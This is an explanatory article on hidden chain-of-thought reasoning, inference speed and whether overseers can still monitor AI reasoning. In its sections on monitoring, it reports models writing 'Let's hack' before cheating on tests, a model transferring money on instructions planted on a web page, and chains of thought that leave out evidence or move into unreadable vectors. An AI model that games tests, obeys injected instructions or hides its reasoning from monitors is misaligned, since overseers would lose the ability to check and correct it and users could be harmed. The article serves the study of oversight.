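# Hidden reasoning tokens and faster inference: can people still check how AI models reason?

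## What are hidden reasoning tokens?

Hidden reasoning tokens are pieces of text that an AI language model writes to work through a problem before it answers, and that the user does not see. OpenAI has hidden most of this text from its users since 2024, when it released o1, its first model to reason this way. Writing out the reasoning helps models with hard problems in mathematics, programming and planning. The people responsible for a model can also read the text to look for reasons why the model did what it did, so AI safety researchers care about who can see it and whether it can be trusted.

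### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Common words are usually one token, but rare words may take several. To produce a token, the computer turns each token in the text so far into a list of numbers called a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector and transforms the result. The top layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software picks one.

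One trip up the stack is a forward pass. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs another forward pass, which now takes that token as part of its input. This goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end. An answer of 500 words therefore takes somewhere near 670 passes. (The computer stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it does not have to work through the whole text afresh each time.)

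Whatever the model writes becomes something it can read, and reasoning models depend on this.

### Working before the answer

A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have trained it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The steps for one answer, or for one step of a longer task, make up its chain of thought, often shortened to CoT. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, used a small problem to explain the idea in a September 2026 article: find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. Written out, the chain of thought might run like this:

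> Try 5 and 5. 5 + 5 = 10. 5 × 5 = 25, not 21. Wait, try 3 and 7. 3 + 7 = 10. 3 × 7 = 21. Both work.

The answer follows:

> The numbers are 3 and 7.

The first guess meets one condition and fails the other. Once the model has written down the failure, every later forward pass has it as input, so the next guess can take account of it. If the model had been forced to begin with its answer, it could not have written out the bad guess first.

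If each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token (real systems divide text a little differently), the chain of thought is 42 tokens long and the answer is 7. A user who sees only the answer sees one token in seven. The proportion is similar in a sample response from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers from the time of GPT-5.5, an earlier model. That response has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens and the other 162 are the answer.

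Real problems take far more reasoning tokens, from a few hundred to tens of thousands depending on the problem, according to the same guide. It advises programmers starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Customers pay for reasoning tokens at the output rate, although they cannot read them. If a programmer sets the token limit too low, the model can reach it while still reasoning, and the customer pays for a response with no visible text.

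Programmers can partly control how many reasoning tokens a model writes through a setting called reasoning effort. For OpenAI's models, the possible values range from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "xhigh", though not every model offers all of them. At any given level, the models still write fewer reasoning tokens for an easy task than for a hard one. Some models also write new reasoning between actions, such as between two web searches, so a long task can produce many separate stretches of reasoning.

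### Why writing helps

Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, and its layout explains much of the benefit of writing out reasoning. Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and the number of layers is fixed. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and government point out that a result from a high layer can get back to a low one only through a written token. They describe the chain of thought as the model's working memory.

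As a rough example, suppose a model has 50 layers. If it must answer at once, its first answer token can depend on at most 50 operations in sequence. If it writes 1,000 reasoning tokens first, that maximum grows to about 50,000. The model may do much less useful work than this, because each token carries only a single choice from the vocabulary to the next pass. But if a problem needs more sequential steps than the model has layers, the model cannot solve it in one pass and has to write intermediate tokens.

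Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The need to write follows from the architecture, but the readability of the text is an observation about current models, which learned to write from human language and mostly still use words in the ordinary way. Nothing in the architecture would stop a model from giving its tokens private meanings.

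### How training produces long chains of thought

Chains of thought are older than reasoning models. In 2022, researchers found that a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" made ordinary language models write out intermediate steps and get more problems right. Developers then began training models to produce these steps through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in math problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests.

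The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a first version, R1-Zero, the researchers had the model write 16 attempts at each question. A simple program gave credit for a correct final answer, and also for putting the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The procedure then compared each attempt with the other fifteen:

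advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Ignoring the credit for format, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts, including all their reasoning tokens, more probable and the tokens in the wrong attempts less probable.

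This score did not depend on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human habits of reasoning would limit the model. Over training, the average response grew steadily longer, until the model was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. It checked its results more often and tried alternatives, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often in its reasoning. Its accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

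For the first 8,200 training steps of the run, the researchers capped responses at 32,768 tokens, and then they doubled the cap. Accuracy and response length both jumped at that point. Models trained this way thus tend to learn on their own to produce longer working when they have room, at least on problems of this sort.

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. A reward for right answers alone gives a model no particular reason to keep its reasoning readable. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on examples of more conversational reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the text easier to follow but the model very slightly worse at its tasks.

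The method is still current. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a reasoning model trained with checkable rewards, by Raschka's account.

### Why overseers read it

A monitor is a person or, usually, another AI model that reads a model's reasoning or actions to find misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing, for instance whether it is cheating on a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses that this depends on both the monitor and the model, since a more capable monitor can detect more from the same text, and some models' text contains less evidence of what they are doing.

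Companies, outside organisations and governments already run monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. When a monitor flags something, the operator can block the response, replace it with a safer action or pass it to a person.

Much of the interest in chains of thought comes from how clearly they turned out to show what a model is doing and why. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that when its reasoning models were about to cheat on a programming task, they often wrote that they would, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could catch them by reading the text. Korbak and colleagues mention a model that followed instructions planted on a web page and wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that saw only the transfer would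 have had to guess whether the user had asked for it.

Training plausibly explains why the chain of thought can reveal more than the answer. Developers penalise answers that look dishonest or harmful, so a model learns to avoid such answers, whatever reasoning led to them. If developers score only the final answer, they put no direct pressure on the chain of thought, which can then show an intention that would be penalised in the answer. In almost all of the 24 test environments in OpenAI's 2025 study, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

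Reliance on the method has therefore grown, along with worry about it. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, describe monitorability as a core part of OpenAI's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. They also expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, similarly concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening.

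### Four senses of "hidden"

People who complain that a model's reasoning is hidden may mean any of four situations, and fixing one may not fix the others. The problem of finding two numbers with sum 10 and product 21 is enough to show how the four differ.

Some reasoning tokens are **withheld from the user**. The model writes its 42 tokens, the company stores them, and the user gets the 7-token answer, perhaps with a summary of the rest. OpenAI's programming interface works this way. The summary is a separate text, and its length may not reflect how much work went into the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a question about the capital of France gets a six-word answer and a reasoning summary of more than seventy words. The company's own monitors can still read the original reasoning, so the developer may have full access to it even when the public has none.

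A hard problem may take 20,000 reasoning tokens instead of the 42 in this example. That is about 15,000 words of trial and error for one answer. Publishing all of it would give people access to the reasoning, but few users would read to the end. A company that handles millions of requests could have people read only a small fraction of them, so in practice other models have to do the reading.

**Written reasoning can be uninformative or misleading.** Suppose a model had opened a file containing the answer key. Its chain of thought might say "Try 3 and 7. Both work", which is true but doesn't mention the file. Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful when it fails to report what determined the answer. Korbak and colleagues allow for this even on hard tasks, where some of the reasoning must be written down, because the written part may be harmless while the incriminating part happens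 elsewhere. OpenAI has found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, according to the technology news site The Stack. The company said that the model's chains of thought had become shorter and often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor would need.

**Some reasoning is never written at all.** A capable model can find 3 and 7 without writing out any steps. It can produce the answer in its first few tokens, doing all the intermediate work in the vectors that pass between its layers, which researchers call latent reasoning. This leaves no text for a company to withhold or a monitor to misread. Astra's chains of thought, which OpenAI describes as "empty or nearly empty", come close to this case. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether such a model left its reasoning out of the text or didn't need to write any. For now, models still have to write out their reasoning for the hardest tasks.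 How long that lasts depends on how much they can do in a single pass, and Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to need written reasoning as models do more of it internally.

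## Why would faster inference lead to longer hidden reasoning?

Inference is the work of running a trained model to produce output. The faster a computer does it, the more reasoning tokens a model can write before its user gets tired of waiting. In 2024 and 2025 several people in the AI industry used this as a reason to want faster chips. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Models give better answers when they write more reasoning tokens.
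2. Users will wait only so long for an answer.
3. Decoding speed, the number of tokens a model writes per second for one user's request, therefore limits how long it can reason.
4. Faster inference raises the limit, so models will reason at greater length.
5. Users want the answer and not the working, so the extra text stays out of sight.

The first four steps come mostly from people talking about hardware. OpenAI supplied part of the fifth when it released o1.

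### Where the argument comes from

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and writes about AI, made an early version of this argument in a 2024 letter, *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*. A person reads only about six tokens per second, but Ng argued that faster generation would help agents, models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and revising their own work. An agent might write hundreds of thousands of tokens "before showing any output to a user", so slow generation would hold back models that were otherwise good enough. Ng praised two chip companies, Groq and SambaNova, for reaching hundreds of tokens per second.

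Cerebras, which builds chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, used the same idea to sell its hardware. When it opened its inference service in August 2024, Cerebras (2024) wrote that "thinking before speaking" could take up to 100 times more tokens, and that only its hardware could do this in real time. In slides for that year's Hot Chips conference, Cerebras (2024) wrote that a product whose agents had to wait several times for the output of ordinary AI chips before replying "would not be viable."

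OpenAI released o1 a few weeks after the Cerebras launch. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), reported that o1 got more problems right when it spent longer thinking, which is the first step of the argument. OpenAI did not mention faster chips, but it listed user experience among its reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought, along with competitive advantage and keeping monitoring possible.

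Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, came closest to making the whole argument in a keynote speech on 18 March 2025. In Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2025), he says that "the more tokens you generate, the smarter your AI", but that if the answer takes too long, "the customer's not going to come back". He also says that if a reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens, computers have to run ten times faster "so that we don't lose our patience waiting for it to think".

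Huang's example was a wedding seating plan with rules about tradition, camera angles and feuding relatives. An older kind of model wrote 439 tokens and got the plan wrong, while DeepSeek's R1 got it right after writing about 8,600, nearly twenty times as many.

Nvidia had a financial reason to make this case. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had lost $589 billion in market value in one day in January 2025 because investors feared that R1's low running costs would reduce spending on chips. A model that needs twenty times as many tokens gives those investors a reason to expect demand for chips to continue. *GTC 2025 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) described the keynote's message as "tokens equal revenue".

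Cerebras also sells speed. OpenAI sells tokens and charges extra for fast ones. LandingAI, which Ng founded, builds AI applications and gains when tokens become cheaper and faster. Most of the people who made the argument would profit if others believed it, so its premises need independent evidence.

### The arithmetic of waiting

The third step of the argument rests on a simple formula:

tokens available = decoding speed × waiting time

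For a user who will wait 10 seconds, it gives these results:

| Decoding speed (tokens per second) | Tokens in 10 seconds | About how many words | Time to write the 8,600-token wedding plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 375 | 2 minutes 52 seconds |
| 750 | 7,500 | 5,600 | 11 seconds |
| 3,400 | 34,000 | 25,500 | 2.5 seconds |

The first speed is typical of a leading model on ordinary hardware. GPT-6 Astra writes 44 to 54 tokens per second, depending on its reasoning effort, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The second is the top speed of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, a version of Astra's predecessor that Cerebras runs for OpenAI. Er (2026) announced this version in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* in August 2026, as a preview for selected customers. The third speed is four and a half times the second.

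These are upper limits, because the same allowance must also cover the answer, and some of the wait is spent processing the prompt and sending data back and forth.

By the formula, a computer only has to run ten times as fast to write ten times the tokens in the same wait. In his speech, Huang multiplied ten times the tokens by ten times the speed and concluded that reasoning needs a hundred times the computation. The second ten is an extra factor only if each token also takes more computing capacity to produce, which could happen in two ways. Huang mentioned one, that reasoning models are more complex. The other is that giving each user faster output reduces the total a data centre can produce. By Huang's figures, a one-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's older Hopper chips could produce 100,000 tokens per second in total if it gave each user 100 per second, but 2.5 million if it grouped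 many requests together and made everybody wait.

### How much does longer reasoning help?

On the 2024 AIME, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek also used, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that did not reason first, solved 12%. Reasoning therefore almost certainly helps on hard problems of this type, but it is less clear how much additional reasoning helps. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy against computing on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the amount of computing by the same factor. If accuracy climbs steadily on such a chart, each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computing as the one before.

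Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* has a more recent curve. The company ran Astra at five levels of reasoning effort on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Wait before one answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3 seconds |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6 seconds |
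| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 37 seconds |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 97 seconds |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 200 seconds |

From low to medium effort, Astra used 77% more tokens and scored nine points higher. From high to max, it used more than twice as many tokens and gained only two points, and from high to xhigh it gained none. The token counts include answers and instructions to tools, so they only roughly measure reasoning length, but the scores clearly level off at higher effort.

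GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar curve. Dubach, in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, used an older version of the same index, on which Sol's score rose from 51 at low effort to 56 at medium, for an extra 11 cents per task. Going from high to max added four points and cost an extra 52 cents. (Artificial Analysis revises the index from time to time, so scores from different versions can't be compared.)

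How good the model is without reasoning also matters. On the version of the index that Artificial Analysis used to compare the two models, Sol scored 28 with reasoning off and 47 at max effort, a gain of 19 points. Astra went from 45 to 53, a gain of eight. The 45 may be an estimate, since Artificial Analysis lists no speed or price for that setting. If it is about right, Astra without reasoning does as well as Sol at xhigh effort and has much less to gain from a long chain of thought.

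By June 2026 Cerebras itself was recommending less reasoning for many jobs. Cerebras' *The Economics of AI Reasoning* (2026) estimates that unlimited reasoning improves results on coding and agent benchmarks by about 20%, but takes five to ten times as many output tokens. Its author reviewed more than 1,000 personal sessions with coding agents and judged that about half the prompts, such as finding a file or converting an image, needed no reasoning. That share reflects one person's work habits, so it shouldn't be taken as a general figure. At least 87.5% of the tokens from Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, were reasoning.

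The same article describes one way long reasoning can do harm. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. As an agent's reasoning fills that space, less is left for using tools, and the software eventually has to compress the earlier text into a summary. Each compression loses detail and makes the agent worse at its job. An agent running on a very fast chip would reach this limit sooner.

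### Is waiting what limits the reasoning?

Huang compared AI models to web search, where people expect an answer almost at once. That seems fair for a question typed into a chat window, but people will wait much longer for a job they have handed over. In the same keynote, Huang called ChatGPT's growing waits "a good thing" because they meant that many people were using it. He also described the pleasure of sending off a research request and having the software read 94 websites. In simulations reported in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model took about 40 minutes per task to operate a computer. At 50 tokens per second, a model could generate 120,000 tokens in that time, though much of the time is spent operating the computer.

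In the Astra measurements, the effort setting determines how long the reasoning is, while the speed stays at 45 to 49 tokens per second. Multiplying the speed by the wait before the answer gives roughly 150 tokens at low effort, 270 at medium and 9,000 at max, about sixty times as many as at low. These numbers are a little too high because part of the wait isn't spent writing. OpenAI sets the effort to medium unless the programmer chooses otherwise.

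At max effort, Sol takes about 92 seconds to begin its answer and writes 102 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*. That works out to about 9,300 reasoning tokens, close to Astra's 9,000. Sol was more than twice as fast as Astra in these measurements, so its users got their answers sooner. However, the two models differ in other ways, and measured speeds vary a good deal from week to week.

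Still, the wait may influence which setting people choose. Someone who uses Astra at medium effort now waits 6 seconds. At max effort the wait is over three minutes, which is too long for conversation. If Astra could write 750 tokens per second, the 9,000 reasoning tokens it uses at max effort would take 12 seconds. Many people would probably accept that wait for a better answer to a hard question, and the model's hidden reasoning would become about thirty times longer. The speed argument is most convincing in this case, but it depends on the user having a hard problem, a slow model, and a setting kept low only because of the delay.

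Price would put some users off. Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, so 34,000 reasoning tokens, the most a user could get in 10 seconds at the highest speed in the table, would cost $1.70 for a single answer. Speed usually costs extra too. OpenAI's fast mode for Astra runs up to twice as fast at twice the price per token, so a customer who uses it to get twice as much reasoning in the same wait pays four times as much.

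OpenAI also limits the length of each response. Its reference page for programmers, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, gives a maximum of 128,000 output tokens. Writing that much would take about 43 minutes at 50 tokens per second, and few people would wait that long. At 3,400 tokens per second, it would take 38 seconds. At that speed, the company's token limit and its customers' budgets would restrict the length of responses more than users' patience would.

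### Other uses for the speed

Faster inference can simply shorten the wait for an answer instead of allowing longer reasoning, and Cerebras now sells Sol Ultrafast mainly on that basis. Er reports that when Cerebras ran the ordinary and Ultrafast versions at the same medium effort on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times sooner with no loss of quality. Cerebras didn't advertise any result from giving both versions the same amount of time and letting the faster one reason for longer.

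Er also compares two models on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Sol Ultrafast finished in about 11 hours, while Claude Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, took 78 hours and reached comparable accuracy. Since these are different models running in different software, the GDPval test is better evidence about speed. Both results come from Cerebras, which sells the faster inference. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, says in SiliconANGLE's *Inference speed gives Cerebras edge in AI infrastructure* (2026) that "everybody wants fast results", but people who want fast results may not want longer reasoning.

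A company can also use extra computing power to make several attempts at a problem at once. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem, o1's score rose from 74% to 83%. When it made 1,000 attempts and used a trained scoring program to rank them, the score rose to 93%. With enough hardware, the attempts can run in parallel, so a thousand can take little longer than the slowest one. Each chain of thought stays the same length, but the total amount of hidden text grows with the number of attempts. A thousand attempts of 8,600 tokens each would produce 8.6 million tokens for one answer.

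Agents are a third use for faster inference, and the one Ng had in mind. A coding agent may read files, search old records, change the code and run tests, making a new request to the model at each step. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) gives the example of a task with 30 requests, where one extra second per request adds half a minute to the job. Faster decoding lets an agent take more steps in the time available. The reasoning at each step may be quite short even when the total for the job runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

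Recent token counts for whole tasks are about that size. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra at max effort used about 27,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 to reach the same score. Astra would take a little over eight minutes to write 27,000 tokens at the 54 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured. In July, on an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) had counted 15,000 tokens per task for Sol and 16,000 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The tasks changed between the two reports, so the rise from 15,000 to 27,000 doesn't show that reasoning got longer.

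### Why the reasoning might get shorter

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, expects the search for speed to shorten models' reasoning instead. Gwern calls their inner monologues "highly wasteful" and lists ways to shrink them. Developers could cut unproductive lines of thought, make the wording terser, and give the model a larger vocabulary so that each token conveys more information. They could then train the model to do the same work in vectors instead of words, and finally compress those vectors into a few forward passes.

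Gwern starts with a programming task that took 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware, and wouldn't be surprised if all the improvements combined cut that to about 10 milliseconds. Even at 3,400 tokens per second, that is time for only 34 tokens, too few for a long written chain of thought. The essay speculates about what engineers could do with enough money and reports no experiment. But it points to a gap in the speed argument, which covers only writing the same text faster. A model can also answer sooner by writing less.

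OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 for efficiency as well as success, to make the model take "a more direct path through a task". A model that needs fewer tokens costs less to run and answers sooner on any chip. DeepSeek didn't penalize R1-Zero for long reasoning, and the model's reasoning kept getting longer during training.

Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third of Sol's tokens on coding tasks at max effort and scored seven points higher. On GDPval tasks, Astra took an average of 24 turns, compared with 45 for Sol, but its score fell. Raschka found from OpenAI's own benchmark charts that Astra needed fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy. Astra was also slower, but only by about a fifth at max effort in Artificial Analysis's side-by-side figures, which is far too little to account for a two-thirds cut in tokens.

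Raschka's explanation is that a better model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to correct. The same pattern appears between models of different sizes. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens for similar performance. OpenAI likewise says that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps.

A model that needs fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy may not use fewer tokens overall. Raschka notes that Astra doesn't necessarily write less than Sol across all effort levels, because people can turn up the effort to get a better result. They can also give Astra harder problems. A problem that took Sol 9,000 tokens may take Astra 3,000, and the user may then move on to one that takes 30,000.

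## What makes inference faster, and which methods leave the reasoning text unchanged?

Faster chips and speculative decoding, a common software technique, speed up inference without changing the text a model writes. Compressed weights, diffusion models, shorter reasoning and reasoning in vectors also speed it up, but all change the text to some degree. Anyone who checks a model's reasoning by reading it needs to know which method is in use, because they can't tell from the speed alone.

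### Why each token takes time

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, usually billions of them. To produce a token, the computer has to move every weight it uses from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. When a chip serves only one request, moving the data takes far longer than the arithmetic, as Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains. This sets an upper limit on speed:

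tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. If a model has 31 billion weights of one byte each, the chip must read 31 gigabytes of weights to generate each token. With a bandwidth of 8 terabytes (8,000 gigabytes) per second, it can generate at most 8,000 ÷ 31, or about 258, tokens per second for one request. The real speed is lower, partly because the chip also has to read its stored results for all the earlier text. The amount of stored data grows with each token, so later tokens in a long chain of thought take longer to generate.

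Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for any one token. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B has 25.2 billion weights but uses about 3.8 billion for each token. At one byte per weight, its limit on the same chip would be about 2,100 tokens per second.

Data centres usually batch requests, meaning they process many together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. Total output rises, but each user's text arrives more slowly because there is more arithmetic to do and more stored text to read. *From Position Risks to Block Survival* (2026), a paper on fast text generation, includes a test of this on one Nvidia H200 chip. A single request ran at 392 tokens per second. With 32 requests at once, total output rose to 4,906 tokens per second, but the median request ran at 196.

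### Keeping the weights on the chip

Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which keep the weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. Memory built into the processor, called SRAM, is much faster, but a chip has room for little of it. Nvidia says each of its Groq 3 chips has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. That is about 19 times the bandwidth in the example above, but a 31-gigabyte model would need at least 62 of these chips. Nvidia puts 256 in a rack. It paid $20 billion to license the technology from the chip company Groq, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*.

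Cerebras fits 44 gigabytes of SRAM on each of its wafer-sized chips. Er explains that the weights stay on the wafers and that Cerebras splits larger models by layer, so each token's data passes from one wafer to the next. A model with a trillion weights, at half a byte each, would need at least 12 wafers.

If all 256 Groq chips read their memory at full speed, the formula would allow a 31-billion-weight model more than a million tokens per second. The highest median speed so far is below 5,000, so memory bandwidth is no longer what limits it. The chips have to exchange partial results many times for each token, and those exchanges take time. Peddie (2026), in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, gives this formula for one exchange:

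transfer time = A + N ÷ B

Here A is a fixed delay before any data moves, N is the amount of data and B is the bandwidth of the link. With only one user, N is small, so A makes up most of the transfer time and a faster link hardly helps. Nvidia reduces A by scheduling every transfer to the exact clock cycle before the run starts, so the chips don't have to exchange messages to arrange transfers.

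All this changes where the weights are stored and how quickly they reach the processor, but not the model's calculations or the probabilities it gives each next token.

### Drafting with a small model

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one reading of the weights. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe a procedure that pairs the large model with a much smaller one:

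1. The small model drafts the next few tokens, for example four.
2. In one pass, the large model works out its own probabilities for each of those positions and for the one after them.
3. The software goes through the draft from left to right, accepting or rejecting each token.
4. At the first rejection, it throws away the rest of the draft and chooses a replacement token. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token using the large model's probabilities.

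The large model can check five tokens in about the time it takes to write one, because the chip reads the weights once either way.

The rule for accepting tokens keeps the small model from influencing the result. The software compares p, the probability that the large model gives a drafted token, with q, the probability that the small model gives it. If p is at least as large as q, the software always accepts the token. Otherwise, it accepts the token with probability p ÷ q. If it rejects the token, it picks a replacement from the tokens that the large model gives a higher probability than the small model does, each with a chance proportional to the difference.

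Suppose the next word in a chain of thought must be "Wait" or "So":

| | "Wait" | "So" |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability | 60% | 40% |
| Small model's probability | 30% | 70% |
| Drafted and accepted | 30% | 40% |
| Added after a rejection | 30% | 0% |
| Final probability | 60% | 40% |

Because the small model drafts "So" too often, the software rejects it in 30% of all cases and writes "Wait" instead. The final probabilities are exactly those of the large model. Leviathan and colleagues prove that this holds for any pair of models. A bad drafter slows the process but can't change the final probabilities. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes the same guarantee for a current system with a purpose-built drafter.

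With speculative decoding, every possible chain of thought is as likely as it is when the large model runs alone. If the large model would write "Let's hack" in one run out of fifty, it will still do so just as often. Two runs may produce different text, but that is also true without speculative decoding.

The gain in speed depends on how often the software accepts a drafted token. If a is the average chance of acceptance and g is the number of tokens in the draft, then

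expected tokens per pass of the large model = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, this gives (1 − 0.328) ÷ 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens. The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of acceptance regardless of the others, which is only roughly true. Drafting also adds time. If the small model takes 5% as long per token as the large one, drafting four tokens makes each round 20% longer, and the speed-up falls from about 3.4 times to 2.8 times.

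Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on an 11-billion-weight Google model that translated English into German. With a 77-million-weight drafter, the model ran 2.6 times as fast when it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and 3.4 times as fast when it always took the most probable token. A drafter ten times larger had more of its tokens accepted, but it took so much longer to write them that the speedups fell to 1.4 and 1.7 times, respectively.

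The arithmetic spent on rejected tokens is wasted. This hardly matters for a single user, because one request leaves most of the chip's circuits idle, but a large batch may need those circuits for other requests. Even so, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that if 80% of drafted tokens are accepted, speculative decoding would raise throughput by 66% for a 70-billion-weight Llama model and double it for a 405-billion-weight one, without raising the cost per token. Current systems usually draft about eight tokens and get three to six from each pass, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*.

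### Speeds in 2026

Several models write faster than GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, whose top speed is 750 tokens per second according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). The phone maker Xiaomi reached 1,000 tokens per second with a trillion-weight model in June 2026, according to its *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026). In August, Nvidia published a test by Artificial Analysis in which Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, ran at 3,431 tokens per second on a rack of Groq 3 chips. In November, EconoTimes reported a speed of 848 tokens per second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (*Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, 2026).

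| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Cerebras wafers | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack | 848 | EconoTimes |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed | one server with eight ordinary GPUs | over 1,000 | Xiaomi |
| Gemma 4 31B, 100,000-token prompt | 256 Groq 3 chips | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
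| Gemma 4 31B, coding problems | 256 Groq 3 chips | 4,767 | Nvidia |

These figures can't be used to rank the hardware, because the models differ in size and the companies measured different things. OpenAI's 750 tokens per second is a maximum, while both Gemma figures are medians. OpenAI says Ultrafast is up to 14 times as fast as standard Sol, but 750 is only about seven times the 102 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for Sol at max effort.

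The Gemma record is for a fairly small model. A model with a trillion weights at half a byte each would take up 500 gigabytes, but a Groq rack has 128 gigabytes of SRAM. For larger models, Nvidia suggests splitting the work between Groq racks and racks of its GPUs. In one arrangement, the Groq chips run the drafter and the GPUs run the large model that checks it. Nvidia's speeds for a two-trillion-weight model are projections.

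Software can also greatly speed up inference on ordinary hardware. DeepSeek's model went from 596 to 848 tokens per second on the same rack in about a month. Nvidia had earlier passed 1,000 tokens per second with Llama 4 Maverick on eight of its Blackwell GPUs, as it reported in *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick*. Software changes, including speculative decoding, had made the model four times as fast.

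### What an overseer receives

Dividing faster inference methods into text-preserving and text-changing ones is useful for anyone checking a model's reasoning. A text-preserving method keeps the probability of every possible chain of thought the same, while a text-changing method alters those probabilities or removes some of the text.

| Method | Effect on the text | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|
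| On-chip memory, faster links, batching | none | the same reasoning, sooner |
| Exact speculative decoding | none | the same reasoning, sooner |
| Lenient speculative decoding | moves towards the small model's habits | full but altered reasoning |
| Weights stored in fewer bits | usually small changes | the reasoning of a slightly different model |
| Diffusion | a different model, which revises as it writes | the finished text, and the drafts if someone saves them |
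| Training for shorter reasoning | less text | what remains |
| Latent reasoning | no text for some or all steps | at most, vectors that need translation |

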